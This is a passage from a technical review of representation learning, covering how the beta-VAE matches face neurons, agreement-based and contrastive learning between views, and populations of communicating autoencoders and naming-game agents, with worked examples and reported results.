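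To test whether the individual neurons mattered, Higgins and colleagues replaced them with random weighted averages of all the neurons, and alignment fell sharply. This suggests that the β-VAE matches the neurons' own axes and not just the information they carry together. A rotation would have been a cleaner test, because the weights in the averages were all positive. Even if the original neurons were independent, the artificial ones would have a correlation of about 0.64.

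The researchers also reconstructed 62 faces that they had left out of the β-VAE's training. They predicted each of 12 latents from one matching neuron and passed these predictions to the decoder. The reconstructions were more recognisable than those from the plain autoencoder, which used 30 neurons, and comparable to those from the ordinary VAE, which used 27.

The β-VAE captured only part of what the neurons represent. A typical model had 11 or 12 usable latents, too few to describe faces fully, and the active appearance model explained more of the neurons' overall activity when it used all its dimensions. The meaning of the latents was also not always clear. When 300 people chose from 17 labels, an average of 32% picked the most popular label for a latent, compared with 12% expected by chance.

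Higgins and colleagues conclude that the visual system may be optimising a disentangling objective. The similarity of the codes is weaker evidence for that claim than for single-factor neurons, because different objectives can produce similar codes. For example, the energy savings that Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues studied could also lead neurons to represent single factors. The study did not compare the β-VAE with an autoencoder followed by ICA, which would have helped to show whether the β-VAE objective itself matters. It also did not test transfer to new tasks or to deliberately excluded combinations, since the 62 new faces were the same kind of centred, frontal photograph as the rest.

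Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing*, extended the approach to people. Human raters could identify what most of their model's latents meant, and together the latents predicted brain activity well. They measured this activity with functional MRI, which combines the signals of many neurons, so their results cannot show whether single human neurons match single latents.

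## What agreement between learners can and cannot select

The networks discussed so far were trained alone. If a second network observes the same scene from another position, we can also train the two to give the scene the same code. Taylor, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2022), in *Socially Supervised Representation Learning*, argue that the differences between the learners' observations then push them towards a more "objective" code, free of the peculiarities of each viewpoint.

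### The argument from agreement

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The learners observe the same state at the same time, each through its own view.
2. Each view also contains private details, which can change while the other view stays the same.
3. Each learner computes its code from its own view alone, and training makes the two codes equal.
4. Therefore neither code depends on private details.

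If a private detail of the first view changes while the second view stays fixed, the second learner's code stays the same because its input has not changed. The two codes are equal, so the first learner's code must stay the same too.

This shows what the code leaves out, but not whether it keeps everything the views share or how it arranges what it keeps.

Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, give the example of two systems that label road users at an intersection. One uses the label "car" where the other distinguishes a sedan from an SUV. The most detailed labels they can always agree on are "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person". These labels are more abstract in that they leave out detail, but the difference between a sedan and an SUV is real, even though only one system detects it. Requiring agreement removes whatever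 one of the learners cannot detect, whether noise or a fact about the world.

### Two learners, two shared factors

Suppose learner 1 sees (s₁, s₂, n₁) and learner 2 sees (s₁, s₂, n₂). All four variables are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each learner outputs one latent:

- learner 1: a s₁ + b s₂ + c n₁
- learner 2: a′ s₁ + b′ s₂ + c′ n₂

The average squared difference between them is

(a − a′)² + (b − b′)² + c² + c′².

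It is zero only if both learners ignore their private variables and give the shared factors the same weights. Nothing determines the values of a and b.

Two learners with two latents each agree perfectly if both output (s₁, s₂), and also if both output the rotated code ((s₁ + s₂)/√2, (s₂ − s₁)/√2). If only one of them rotated its code, they would disagree. Requiring agreement therefore makes the learners use the same axes but does not determine which axes, so a rotated code remains possible, as it does for a single learner. Non-Gaussian factors, which would help ICA, do not help here because two identical codes agree whatever their distribution.

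If both learners receive (s₁, s₂, n₁), they can keep n₁ and still agree, so agreement filters out nothing. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* makes the same point about a second view that is identical to the first.

Training for agreement also fails to remove a flaw that both sensors share. Suppose both cameras produce yellower images as the room warms up. The amount of yellow is then a third shared variable, and the agreement loss treats it exactly like s₁ and s₂. Adding a sensor without the flaw would help, but adding more cameras of the same kind would not. Karakasis and Saad list as one of the field's open questions how to distinguish the factor of interest from a confounder that the views share.

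### Noisy views

Both learners in the example see the shared factors perfectly, but when sensors are noisy, requiring exact agreement can be too strict. Karakasis and Saad trace the exact requirement to Gács and Körner, who in 1973 defined the common information of two variables as the largest entropy of any quantity that one can compute exactly from either variable alone.

Let A, B and C be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. If one learner sees (A, B) and the other sees (A, C), they can agree on A, which is 1 bit. If instead the first sees only the product A·B and the second only A·C, the products have a correlation of 1/3, but all four combinations of their values occur, so a code that always agrees must give every value the same label. Two Gaussian variables whose correlation is below 1 also have no common information in this sense.

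Practical methods therefore require only approximate agreement. Karakasis and Saad describe one by Kleinman and colleagues that trains a VAE with a penalty on the KL divergence between the posteriors from the two views. Hotelling introduced a much older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), in 1936. It finds the pair of linear combinations, one from each view, that correlate most strongly, then the next strongest pair, and so on.

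Noise can help to choose the axes. Suppose each learner's reading of each factor has its own noise, and the two learners' readings have a correlation of 0.8 for s₁ and 0.5 for s₂. If both learners mix their standardised readings equally, the mixtures have a correlation of 0.65. CCA therefore selects s₁ first and s₂ second. If both correlations were 0.8, any mixture used by both learners would also have a correlation of 0.8, and the axes would again be arbitrary, as in PCA with equal variances.

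*Multi-View Causal Discovery without Non-Gaussianity (2025)* relies on a condition of this kind. In its linear model, the shared sources can be determined up to order and sign if the noise is sufficiently diverse, even if everything is Gaussian. *Inference on covariance structure in high-dimensional multi-view data (2025)* also uses a linear model with Gaussian factors, but it estimates the factors only up to a rotation.

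### Collapse and its remedies

In the two-learner example, setting every weight to zero also makes the squared difference zero. The learners then agree perfectly because their codes are constant, which is called collapse.

In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992), Becker and Hinton proposed an early form of learning by agreement to replace the external teacher that supervised training needs. Small networks, called modules, receive different parts of the input and learn to produce outputs that agree, on the assumption that the parts have a common cause.

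The inputs were pairs of random dot patterns, one for each eye, in which depth appears only as a sideways shift between them. Each module received a patch of the left image and the matching patch of the right image, and the neighbouring module received the adjacent pair. Because the dots were random, neighbouring patches had only the depth of the surface in common. The modules learned to detect depth with no built-in information about a third dimension.

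In a follow-up paper, Becker and Hinton, in *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, explain that minimising the squared difference usually makes both modules produce the same constant. They instead maximise

I = ½ log [V(d₁ + d₂) / V(d₁ − d₂)],

where d₁ and d₂ are the outputs and V is the variance over the training examples. Suppose each output is a signal with variance 1 plus independent noise with variance 0.25. The two variances in the ratio are 4.5 and 0.5, so I = ½ log 9 = 1.10 nats. Making both outputs ten times smaller reduces the squared difference a hundredfold but leaves I unchanged, so shrinking the code no longer helps.

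The follow-up also handles breaks in a surface, where the first premise fails because patches on either side no longer share a depth. Becker and Hinton trained five predictors of a patch's depth from its neighbours, one for unbroken surfaces and four for breaks in different places. Other units learned to detect the breaks and select the right predictor. *Semantic representations emerge in biologically inspired ensembles of cross-supervising neural networks (2025)* also studies networks that teach one another, as a possible account of how parallel subnetworks in the brain learn.

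Negative examples are another remedy. Contrastive methods train an encoder to give similar codes to two views of the same scene and dissimilar codes to views of different scenes. The common InfoNCE loss in effect trains the encoder to pick out the matching view from K candidates. A constant code gives every candidate the same score, so its loss is log K, or 5.5 nats for 256 candidates.

A third approach, Barlow Twins, pushes the correlation between matching latents of the two codes towards 1 and the correlation between non-matching latents towards 0. A constant code fails the first requirement. But in the two-learner example, rotating both codes by 45° leaves all these correlations unchanged, so this constraint does not determine the axes either.

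Taylor and colleagues use autoencoders, so they can penalise a constant code by making learner 1 reconstruct its own input from its code. But this loss rewards learner 1 for encoding n₁, which the agreement loss penalises. Another of their losses avoids this conflict by having learner 1 decode learner 2's code and comparing the result with learner 1's input. In the linear example, a constant code gives a squared error of 3. A code containing s₁ and s₂ reduces the error to 1, the minimum possible because learner 2 has no information about n₁. However, this loss does not penalise learner 2 for also encoding n₂ unless the code is narrow or noisy.

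Taylor and colleagues also add noise to the codes that the learners exchange. Together with reconstruction, the noise makes the learners space their codes further apart, because the decoder would otherwise confuse the codes. Noise alone would not prevent collapse, because constant codes would still have the smallest average difference.

None of these remedies guarantees that agreement reflects something the views share. Karakasis and Saad warn that sufficiently flexible encoders can produce spurious agreement. For example, two large networks could memorise 1,000 training pairs and assign each pair its own arbitrary number. Their codes would agree within each pair and vary across pairs, even if the views had nothing in common. Testing the networks on new pairs would reveal the problem.

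### Content and style

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove that, under certain conditions, agreement keeps everything the views share and nothing else. They call the factors that stay the same in both views the content c, and those that may change the style s. The two views are f(c, s) and f(c, s̃).

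The theorem assumes that f is smooth and invertible, that every style factor has some chance of changing, and that the number of content factors is known. The encoder has that many latents, each between 0 and 1, and is trained to minimise the squared difference between the two codes minus the entropy of the code. The entropy term rules out a constant code. Every encoder that reaches the minimum outputs an invertible function h(c) of the content factors c. The factors do not have to be independent, and the content may influence the style.

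h can be any such function that spreads the codes evenly, so it can mix the content factors completely. The proof depends on this freedom. To show that the minimum is attainable, von Kügelgen and colleagues apply Darmois's construction, which generally mixes the factors, to the content. The theorem therefore identifies the content as a block but does not determine its axes.

The test used synthetic data with five content and five style factors. When all the style factors changed and all the factors were independent, the code predicted the content with an R² of 1.00 and the style with an R² of 0.07. When the content influenced the style, the scores were 0.99 for content and 0.80 for style. In that case the content alone predicts much of the style, so the 0.80 does not necessarily mean that style leaked into the code.

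A test on rendered images shows that the choice of views matters a lot. Each image showed one of seven kinds of object under coloured lighting, and each pair of views was two altered versions of the same image, passed through the same encoder.

| How the views differed | Object class | Object position | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
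| Both | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

A score of 1 means perfect prediction from the code, and guessing the class would give about 0.14. With small crops alone, the encoder kept the background colour and lost the object, probably because two crops often share the background but not the object. Both are real features of the image, and the choice of views determines which one the code keeps.

### What separates the shared factors

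A method needs further assumptions to separate a block into single factors. Nelson and colleagues report that InfoNCE determines the code up to a rigid transformation if, roughly speaking, the changes between views are equally large in every direction of the true latent space. ICA could then identify the rotation under its usual conditions. But nobody can check the condition on the changes without the true factors.

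*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* obtains separate factors by combining independence with a particular kind of noise. The two views can come from different mixing functions, such as two types of brain scanner, but the noise has to affect each source separately before the mixing. A classifier learns to tell matching pairs of views from mismatched ones. Its output has the form

Σᵢ ψᵢ(h₁ᵢ(x₁), h₂ᵢ(x₂)),

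where h₁ᵢ and h₂ᵢ are latent i of the two learners and ψᵢ is a learned function. The classifier thus compares the learners one latent at a time and adds up the results. The ideal classifier for the true sources has the same form, because the noise in one source is unrelated to the noise in the others. A code that mixes the sources generally cannot reproduce this sum.

Gaussian variables are again an exception. If all the sources are standard Gaussians with equal Gaussian noise, rotating both codes leaves every latent with the same kind of noise, so the sum keeps its form. The theorem excludes this case by requiring "sufficiently distinct views", which means that the distribution of the noisy sources must vary richly enough with the true ones. Additive Gaussian noise never meets this requirement when there are two or more sources. When the requirement is met, the learners recover each source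 up to noise and a separate invertible distortion, and matching latents represent the same source. The method fails without any noise, because each view then determines the other.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* uses pairs of images that differ in k factors, without labels for which ones. It relies on the shared factors varying from pair to pair. Suppose the factors are position, size and colour. One pair shares position and size, and another shares position and colour. Each pair alone identifies only a block of two factors, but together they isolate position, the only factor in both blocks.

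The theorem requires that, for every factor, two such sets have some probability of overlapping in that factor alone. If every pair shared the same set of factors, the overlap would always be that whole set, and the axes inside it would stay arbitrary. The theorem also assumes that k is known, that the factors are independent with the same continuous distribution, and that the mapping from factors to images is smooth and invertible.

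The practical version, Ada-GVAE, modifies the β-VAE and does not need to know k:

1. Encode both images and calculate, for each latent, the KL divergence between the two posteriors.
2. Set a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest of these values, and treat the latents below it as shared. With values of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, the threshold is 1.55 and the first two latents count as shared.
3. Replace the two posteriors of each shared latent with their average, then train with the usual reconstruction and KL terms.

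If two images differ only in s₁, a code with aligned axes can average the latent for s₂ across them without losing information. If the axes are rotated by 45°, both latents differ between the images, so averaging either one loses part of that difference.

On five test sets, including the real photographs of MPI3D, models trained on pairs were consistently more disentangled than the unsupervised ones. They usually did best at β = 1, so they did not need a large β. On MPI3D, they did better when fewer factors changed within a pair. The researchers also chose the best models by reconstruction loss, without labels, which had not worked for unsupervised models. But they created the pairs by resampling known, independent factors. In a video, factors such as an object's position and its shadow may always change together, and then no pair would separate them.

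### Several partial views

With more than two learners, different groups of learners may share different factors. Suppose a camera, a microphone and a touch sensor record objects falling onto a table. The camera and the microphone both register the time of impact, the camera and the touch sensor register the shape, and the microphone and the touch sensor register the hardness. No factor reaches all three sensors, so a code that all three agree on would be constant. But agreement within each pair isolates the one factor that pair shares.

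*Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities (2026)* studies when such pairs are enough to recover the latent subspace that the sources share, even if no example includes every type of data. This work extends the filter to incomplete data but does not determine the axes within the subspace.

*Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing (2026)* proves a stronger result, that single factors, both shared and private, can be recovered when no factor reaches every source. Knowing which sources share a factor helps to identify it, as in the example of the falling objects. But if the camera and the touch sensor both register size as well as shape, the two factors reach the same sources, and agreement alone cannot separate them. The theorem therefore adds a sparsity assumption, under which a code that mixed the factors would need more causal links than the true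 one.

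## Populations of autoencoders that exchange codes

An encoder and a decoder that train only with each other can learn any code that works for the pair, even one that no other decoder could read. In *Shaping representation through communication*, Tieleman, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) compare such codes to the private expressions of people who often talk to each other, which outsiders sometimes can't follow. Languages with many speakers tend to be simpler and more regular than those of small groups, so the team tested whether a code shared by many networks is also more abstract.

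### Random partners

Their community-based autoencoder has K encoders and K decoders, all with the same architecture but separate weights. Each training step has three parts:

1. Pick one encoder and one decoder at random.
2. Encode a batch of images with the first and rebuild them with the second.
3. Update both networks to reduce the squared error.

With K = 32, there are 1,024 possible encoder-decoder pairs. Each encoder gets no information about which decoder will receive its code, so the code has to work for all of them. Each decoder likewise has to work with codes from every encoder.

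Random pairing discourages private codes but doesn't rule them out. Suppose encoder 1 represents a number s as (s, 1) and encoder 2 represents it as (−s, −1). A decoder that multiplies the two latents recovers s from either code. The second latent identifies the encoder, so the encoders don't need to share a code.

Tieleman and colleagues looked for signatures by training a linear classifier to predict which encoder had produced a given code. They used MNIST and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories.

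| Community size | Guessing | MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

On MNIST the signatures nearly disappeared in large communities, but on CIFAR-100 the classifier always identified the encoder correctly. Its accuracy doesn't measure how much the codes differed, since an encoder that added a small constant to one latent would be just as easy to identify. To remove the signatures, the researchers added a penalty that is lowest when the classifier gives every encoder the same probability.

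Pairing learners at random, like training two learners to agree, favours a common code but does not determine its axes, because the whole community could use the same rotated code.

### What larger communities gained

Tieleman and colleagues trained communities of up to 32 encoders on MNIST and up to eight on CIFAR-100. They then froze the encoders and trained a linear classifier to predict each image's category from its code. On MNIST, accuracy mostly rose with community size. On CIFAR-100, communities did better than single autoencoders, but adding members beyond two to four brought no clear gain.

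Communities also have more weights than a single autoencoder and more chances of starting from good initial weights, so the researchers compared them with equally large sets of autoencoders trained separately. The communities still did better, though the researchers describe the gains as small in absolute terms. Larger communities reconstructed the images less accurately, so they seem to have lost some pixel detail while making the category easier to read.

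A second test compared the codes with human judgements. For 68 categories of CIFAR-100, people had listed visual attributes such as "has whiskers". The researchers averaged the codes in each category, then calculated how similar every pair of categories was, once using the averaged codes and once using the human attributes. The two sets of similarities matched better as the community grew.

Both tests concern class-level content, and neither checks whether individual latents match individual factors. The experiments always used equal numbers of encoders and decoders. Training one encoder with several decoders would show whether the benefit requires several encoders. It might only require switching decoders too often for the encoder to adapt to any one of them.

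### Later studies of population size

Most later work on populations uses referential games instead of reconstruction. A sender sees an object and sends a message, and a receiver uses the message to pick that object from several candidates. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, used larger datasets, harder tasks and larger populations. According to a review, *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), they found that larger populations did not consistently generalise better or produce codes that new learners picked up more easily.

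One possible reason is that the agents are too similar. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) notes that earlier studies gave every agent the same capacity and learning speed, and suggests that population size matters only when agents differ. *Revisiting populations in multi-agent communication*, which Tieleman co-wrote, instead attributes the problem to the training procedure. Receivers adapt to the senders they train with, which limits the effect of the population, much as signatures do for autoencoders. The paper proposes dividing the agents into groups to isolate sender–receiver pairs from one another. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* reports that changing the training set-up restored the effect, so that larger populations developed more compositional codes, in which the parts of a message have their own meanings.

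Networks that did not help to create a code can also learn it. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023), image networks with different architectures, training objectives or training data developed a single shared code. A new network learned this code faster than the enlarged community could develop another one from scratch. Analysis with sparse autoencoders showed that the messages represented some higher-level concepts as well as low-level features of the image.

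Successful communication alone would not have shown this. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch with a generic visual processor* describes an earlier experiment in which networks trained on photographs could also communicate about blobs of random noise. Their messages must have represented some low-level features, since the noise contained no objects.

### Socially supervised learning

In Tieleman's communities, every network sees the same images. Taylor and colleagues wanted to know what happens when each learner has its own view. In their method, learner i encodes its image xᵢ and adds random noise to get a message mᵢ. It can decode its own message, giving dᵢ(mᵢ), or another learner's, giving dᵢ(mⱼ). Training combines the three losses described earlier with a fourth, decoding-to-decoding, each with an adjustable weight:

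- autoencoding (AE), ‖dᵢ(mᵢ) − xᵢ‖²: rebuild your own image from your own message;
- message-to-message (MTM), ‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖²: send the same message as the other learner;
- decoding-to-input (DTI), ‖dᵢ(mⱼ) − xᵢ‖²: rebuild your own image from the other learner's message;
- decoding-to-decoding (DTD), ‖dᵢ(mᵢ) − dᵢ(mⱼ)‖²: get the same reconstruction from both messages.

The learners have no access to each other's images or weights, but gradients pass from one learner's decoder to the other's encoder. An encoder therefore gets detailed feedback on how to make its messages easier for the other learner to decode.

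The main experiments used populations of three learners and 50,000 rounds of training, with a random pair trained in each round. The datasets were MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories. Taylor and colleagues tried 400 settings on each dataset and ranked them by how well a linear classifier could predict the category from the code. The best results came with a noise standard deviation of about 0.67. The table shows four of the settings for MNIST.

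| Setting | AE | MTM | DTI | DTD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTI alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 95.1% |
| mostly AE, with MTM | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 92.3% |
| plain autoencoder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87.3% |
| MTM alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11.4% |

With MTM alone the code collapsed, and 11.4% is about what one gets by always guessing the same digit. The researchers were surprised that no good setting gave DTD much weight. They suspect that the decoders can satisfy DTD by ignoring the message and always producing the same image.

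Choosing the best of 400 settings favours lucky results, and the ranking uses labels. But in repeated runs with ten seeds, both top settings were still significantly better than the plain autoencoder. They also beat it on CIFAR-10, where AE with MTM did better than DTI.

The advantage was largest when the classifier had few labelled images. With ten from CIFAR-10, its loss was about a tenth of what it was with the plain autoencoder's code. But the paper's 80:20 split leaves eight of those images for training and two for testing, too few for the exact ratio to be reliable.

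As in the community experiments, the codes that were best for classification gave worse reconstructions. Shifting weight from AE to DTI on MNIST raised both accuracy and reconstruction error.

Taylor and colleagues also tested whether the learners shared a code by training a classifier on one learner's code and applying it to another's. On MNIST this worked well for both top settings. On CIFAR-10 it worked only for AE with MTM, and much less well. DTI stayed close to chance there, but its codes were still better for classification than the plain autoencoder's, so the improvement does not require a common code.

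### The label inside the pairs

In each round, Taylor's program picked a class, such as the digit 7, and gave each learner a different image of that class, rather than views of one object from two positions. The two images of a 7 could differ in slant, width and stroke thickness, and usually shared little except being a 7.

The pairing therefore tells the learners which images belong to the same class. With DTI, we can calculate what this does. Let μ be the average image of the class. Once the class is known, learner j's message contains essentially no further information about learner i's image, so

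average ‖dᵢ(mⱼ) − xᵢ‖² = average ‖dᵢ(mⱼ) − μ‖² + average ‖xᵢ − μ‖².

The last term doesn't depend on the networks, so minimising the DTI loss is the same as training them to turn each image of a 7 into the average 7, each image of a 3 into the average 3, and so on. This is supervised learning with one target image per class. The networks never receive the names of the digits, which the linear classifier supplies later.

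The high MNIST score is therefore unsurprising, because the pairing provides the information the classifier is tested on. The calculation also suggests why DTI did less well on CIFAR-10. The average cat image and the average dog image are both blurs, so they are poor targets for learning to tell cats from dogs.

Taylor and colleagues use the class to stand for the hidden state of the environment, and they acknowledge that the shared context can count as weak supervision. But two robots looking at the same cat would both see its colour, size and pose as well as its species. Agreement between them would not necessarily favour the species over those other features, so these results provide little evidence about whether different viewpoints make a code more objective.

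To check whether the different views mattered, the researchers gave all the learners the same image. On MNIST, neither of the top settings was then significantly better than the plain autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, DTI also lost its advantage, but AE with MTM kept a significant part of its gain. The remaining gain can't come from class labels, since identical images provide none. Matching another network's code may discourage features that depend on one network's starting weights.

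Using identical images removes both the differences between the views and the class information, so this test can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show whether several learners are needed. A better control would train a single autoencoder on the same pairs, for example to encode one image of a 7 and rebuild another, with the same noise and total number of weights. If it also reached 95.1%, the pairs would explain the whole gain. A second control would keep several learners but form the pairs without labels, for example from two cameras pointed at the same object.

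### Do the two studies conflict?

Taylor and colleagues note that their method reduces to Tieleman's when every learner sees the same image and the only loss is DTI. This setup gave no gain in their experiments, which seems to contradict Tieleman's earlier result.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Tieleman and colleagues found small gains, which on MNIST grew with community size up to 32. Taylor's populations had only three learners, so a real effect could have been too small to detect. Differences in method could also matter. Tieleman's encoders sometimes train with every decoder and are penalized for signatures, whereas under DTI alone Taylor's encoders never train with their own decoder and their messages contain noise. The part of the CIFAR-10 gain that remained with identical images gives some support to the earlier claim, although it came from matching codes directly.

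### Agreeing only on the category

Learners that have to agree on their whole codes can't keep private details in them. *Mixture Representation Learning with Coupled Autoencoders* (Marghi, Gala and Sümbül, 2020) avoids this by dividing the code into two parts. Each VAE, called an arm, assigns a probability to each of several categories and has continuous latents for variation within a category. The arms have to agree on the category, but each keeps its own continuous latents.

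The pairs come from altered copies of a single example, made without class labels. A separate generative network learns to make realistic variations that should leave the category unchanged. This builds in an assumption about what counts as a category, as does the choice of views in other agreement methods.

To prevent collapse into a single category, Marghi and colleagues measure disagreement relative to how much the category probabilities vary within a batch:

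d² = Σₖ (log cₐₖ / σₐₖ − log c_bₖ / σ_bₖ)²,

where cₐₖ is the probability that arm a gives to category k, and σₐₖ is its standard deviation over the batch. Suppose the two logarithms differ by 0.1. With both standard deviations at 1, this adds 0.01 to the penalty. With both at 0.1, it adds 1. A nearly constant code therefore makes small disagreements expensive.

The table shows how often the learned categories matched the known ones, averaged over ten runs. JointVAE and CascadeVAE are single VAEs that also combine a category with continuous latents.

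| Data | Chance | JointVAE | CascadeVAE | Two coupled VAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| dSprites shapes | 33.3% | 44.8% | 78.8% | 96.3% |
| Neuron types | 6.3% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 38.8% |

On MNIST, the lead over CascadeVAE is smaller than the spread between runs. The gain on dSprites is clearer, and it is in shape, which was hard to read linearly from the original β-VAE's code. The continuous latents did not improve in the same way, with a disentanglement score of 90.0 compared with 90.5 for CascadeVAE. Agreement improved the part of the code that the arms had to share but left the axes of the private part about as good as before.

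The neuron data covered the activity of 5,000 genes in 22,365 brain cells. An earlier study had sorted the cells into 115 types, the rarest with only 16 cells. An accuracy of 38.8% is low, though about three times that of JointVAE. The types also come from that study's analysis, so disagreement with them is not always an error.

Marghi and colleagues then changed the continuous latents of two cells while holding their types fixed. Expression of the genes that biologists use to recognise those types stayed steady in the coupled model, but it changed for five of the ten genes in JointVAE. This suggests the coupled model separates a cell's type from its current state more cleanly than JointVAE does.

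Adding more arms raised the accuracy on neurons further, over three runs. The paper also proves that more arms increase confidence in the correct category, because independent evidence multiplies. If one copy of a cell favours type A over type B by 2 to 1, two independent copies favour it by 4 to 1, which raises the probability of A from 67% to 80%. But copies made from the same cell tend to resemble it and each other, and two identical copies would still give only 2 to 1.

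This work comes closer than Taylor's to separating the effect of several learners from that of paired data. Training JointVAE on the altered copies did not help, so extra data alone does not explain the improvement. Two separate arms also did better than two arms with shared weights, which keep the pairs and the agreement but form only one network. This is direct evidence that a second network helps, although only on MNIST, where the results vary a lot between runs.

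The Allen Institute, where all three researchers worked, has since used several coupled arms in a tool called MMIDAS. According to the institute's *New AI method sheds light on brain cell diversity*, MMIDAS identifies cell types and the variation within them in one step, whereas earlier methods first sorted cells into groups and then looked for variation within each.

### Naming games

In the methods so far, gradients or penalties connect the learners directly. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, let two learners influence each other only through names. Each learner has a VAE, and each name corresponds to a Gaussian cluster in its latent space. The learners look at the same object, know that they are doing so, and take turns as speaker and listener:

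1. The speaker encodes its view as z_S and draws a name w′ at random, with probability P(w′|z_S).
2. The listener compares w′ with its current name w. It accepts w′ with probability min(1, P(z_L|w′)/P(z_L|w)), where z_L is its own code.
3. After going through all the objects, the listener updates its clusters and its VAE to fit the names it now has.

The procedure combines the learners' evidence properly even though no one tells them whether a name is correct. Suppose that all names are equally likely initially, and that the speaker's view favours name A over name B by 3 to 1 and the listener's by 2 to 1. The speaker proposes A three quarters of the time, and a listener holding B always accepts it. A listener holding A receives B a quarter of the time and accepts it half of the time. The listener therefore switches from B to A with probability 3/4 and from A to B with probability 1/8. In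 the long run it holds A six times as often as B, which is the correct result of combining 3 to 1 with 2 to 1.

Taniguchi and colleagues prove this in general. The game is a form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a probability distribution, and it samples the names that a single observer with access to both codes would infer. The proof assumes exact sampling at every step, but the neural network version only approximates this.

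In the experiments, one learner saw the original image and the other saw the same image rotated by 45° for MNIST and by 25° for photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetables. The learners had ten names to choose from, matching the true number of categories. The scores below measure how well each learner's names match the true categories (1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

| Condition | MNIST: learner A | MNIST: learner B | Fruits: learner A | Fruits: learner B |
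|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| No communication | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Listener always accepts | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Central model with both codes | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Communication improved the categories without any labels, but listeners had to be able to reject names. A listener that accepts every name ignores its own evidence and copies the speaker's mistakes. On the fruit images, accepting every name was worse than not communicating.

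The central model did about as well as the naming game, as the theorem predicts. The advantage therefore comes from combining the two codes, and the game lets the learners do this without inspecting each other's codes. But the central model also contains two VAEs, so the comparison doesn't show whether one network trained on both views would do as well.

A rotated digit contains almost the same information as the original, so neither learner received anything important that the other lacked. The improvement must have another source, such as the two networks making different mistakes. Views that hide different parts of an object would better test whether communication can combine partial knowledge.

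### Communication without a common code

Learners can also communicate without agreeing on a code. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021) trained agents to cooperate in simple games. Each agent has its own autoencoder, which compresses features of what the agent sees into a short discrete message. The agent broadcasts this message, and the others learn how to respond to it through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions.

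No loss term pushes the agents' codes to be similar, and Lin and colleagues note that different agents can use the same symbol for different things. This works because a receiver gets each sender's message at a separate position in its input, so it can learn each sender's code individually. The position also identifies the sender, which is the kind of information Tieleman's penalty was meant to remove from messages.

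The experiments used three games. In the first, two agents each see a CIFAR-10 photograph and have to name the category of the other agent's photograph. In the second, two agents have to open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents search a grid for a goal.

| Method | Photographs (reward) | Doors (reward) | Goal (steps needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
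| Messages learned from reward | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| The same, with added incentives to send and use messages | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| Autoencoder messages | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

Learning messages from reward alone is difficult because a message is useful only once a receiver can interpret it, and a receiver can't learn to interpret messages that are still random. An autoencoder gives each message a stable relation to what the sender sees before any receiver has learned to use it. Also training the messages with reinforcement learning made the results worse in two of the games and left them about the same in the third.

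The experiments show that a reconstruction code is a good starting point for communication, but not that communication improved the code, because rewards did not shape the messages in the best-performing version. Lin and colleagues point out that their agents broadcast whatever they observe, which could fail when an agent has to select the information that others need.

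## Agents that answer different questions: communication as a source of separate factors

When every learner has the same task, they can all share a rotated code without performing worse. This changes if different learners need different parts of the information. In *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks*, Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues (2020) train one network to observe a physical system and others to answer different questions about it. The loss penalizes each latent that the observer sends.

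### Mass and charge

Suppose the observer has measured a particle's mass m and charge q. One agent has to predict how the particle will move after a collision with an uncharged object, which depends only on m. Another has to predict the force on the particle in an electric field, which depends only on q.

The observer could store (m, q) or, in suitable units, (m + q, m − q). Both codes have two latents and contain the same information. With the first code, each agent needs one latent, so the observer sends two in total. With the second, an agent that needs only the mass has to add both latents and halve the result. Each agent needs both latents, so the observer sends four in total.

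The journal version, by Poulsen Nautrup et al. (2022), turns this idea into a definition. A code is operationally meaningful for a set of experiments if it meets three conditions:

1. Sufficient: the code allows the agents to predict the result of every experiment.
2. Minimal: no sufficient code has fewer latents.
3. Efficiently communicable: each agent can work from a subset of the latents, and the total number sent to all agents is as small as possible.

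The second condition removes properties that no question depends on, such as the particle's colour. The third rules out the sum and difference, but it allows any invertible rescaling of a single latent, such as m³ instead of m.

The third condition can still leave factors mixed. If one agent needs only m and the other needs both m and q, the observer sends three latents in total whether the code is (m, q) or (m, m + q), so the definition does not favour either code.

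### The losses and the filter

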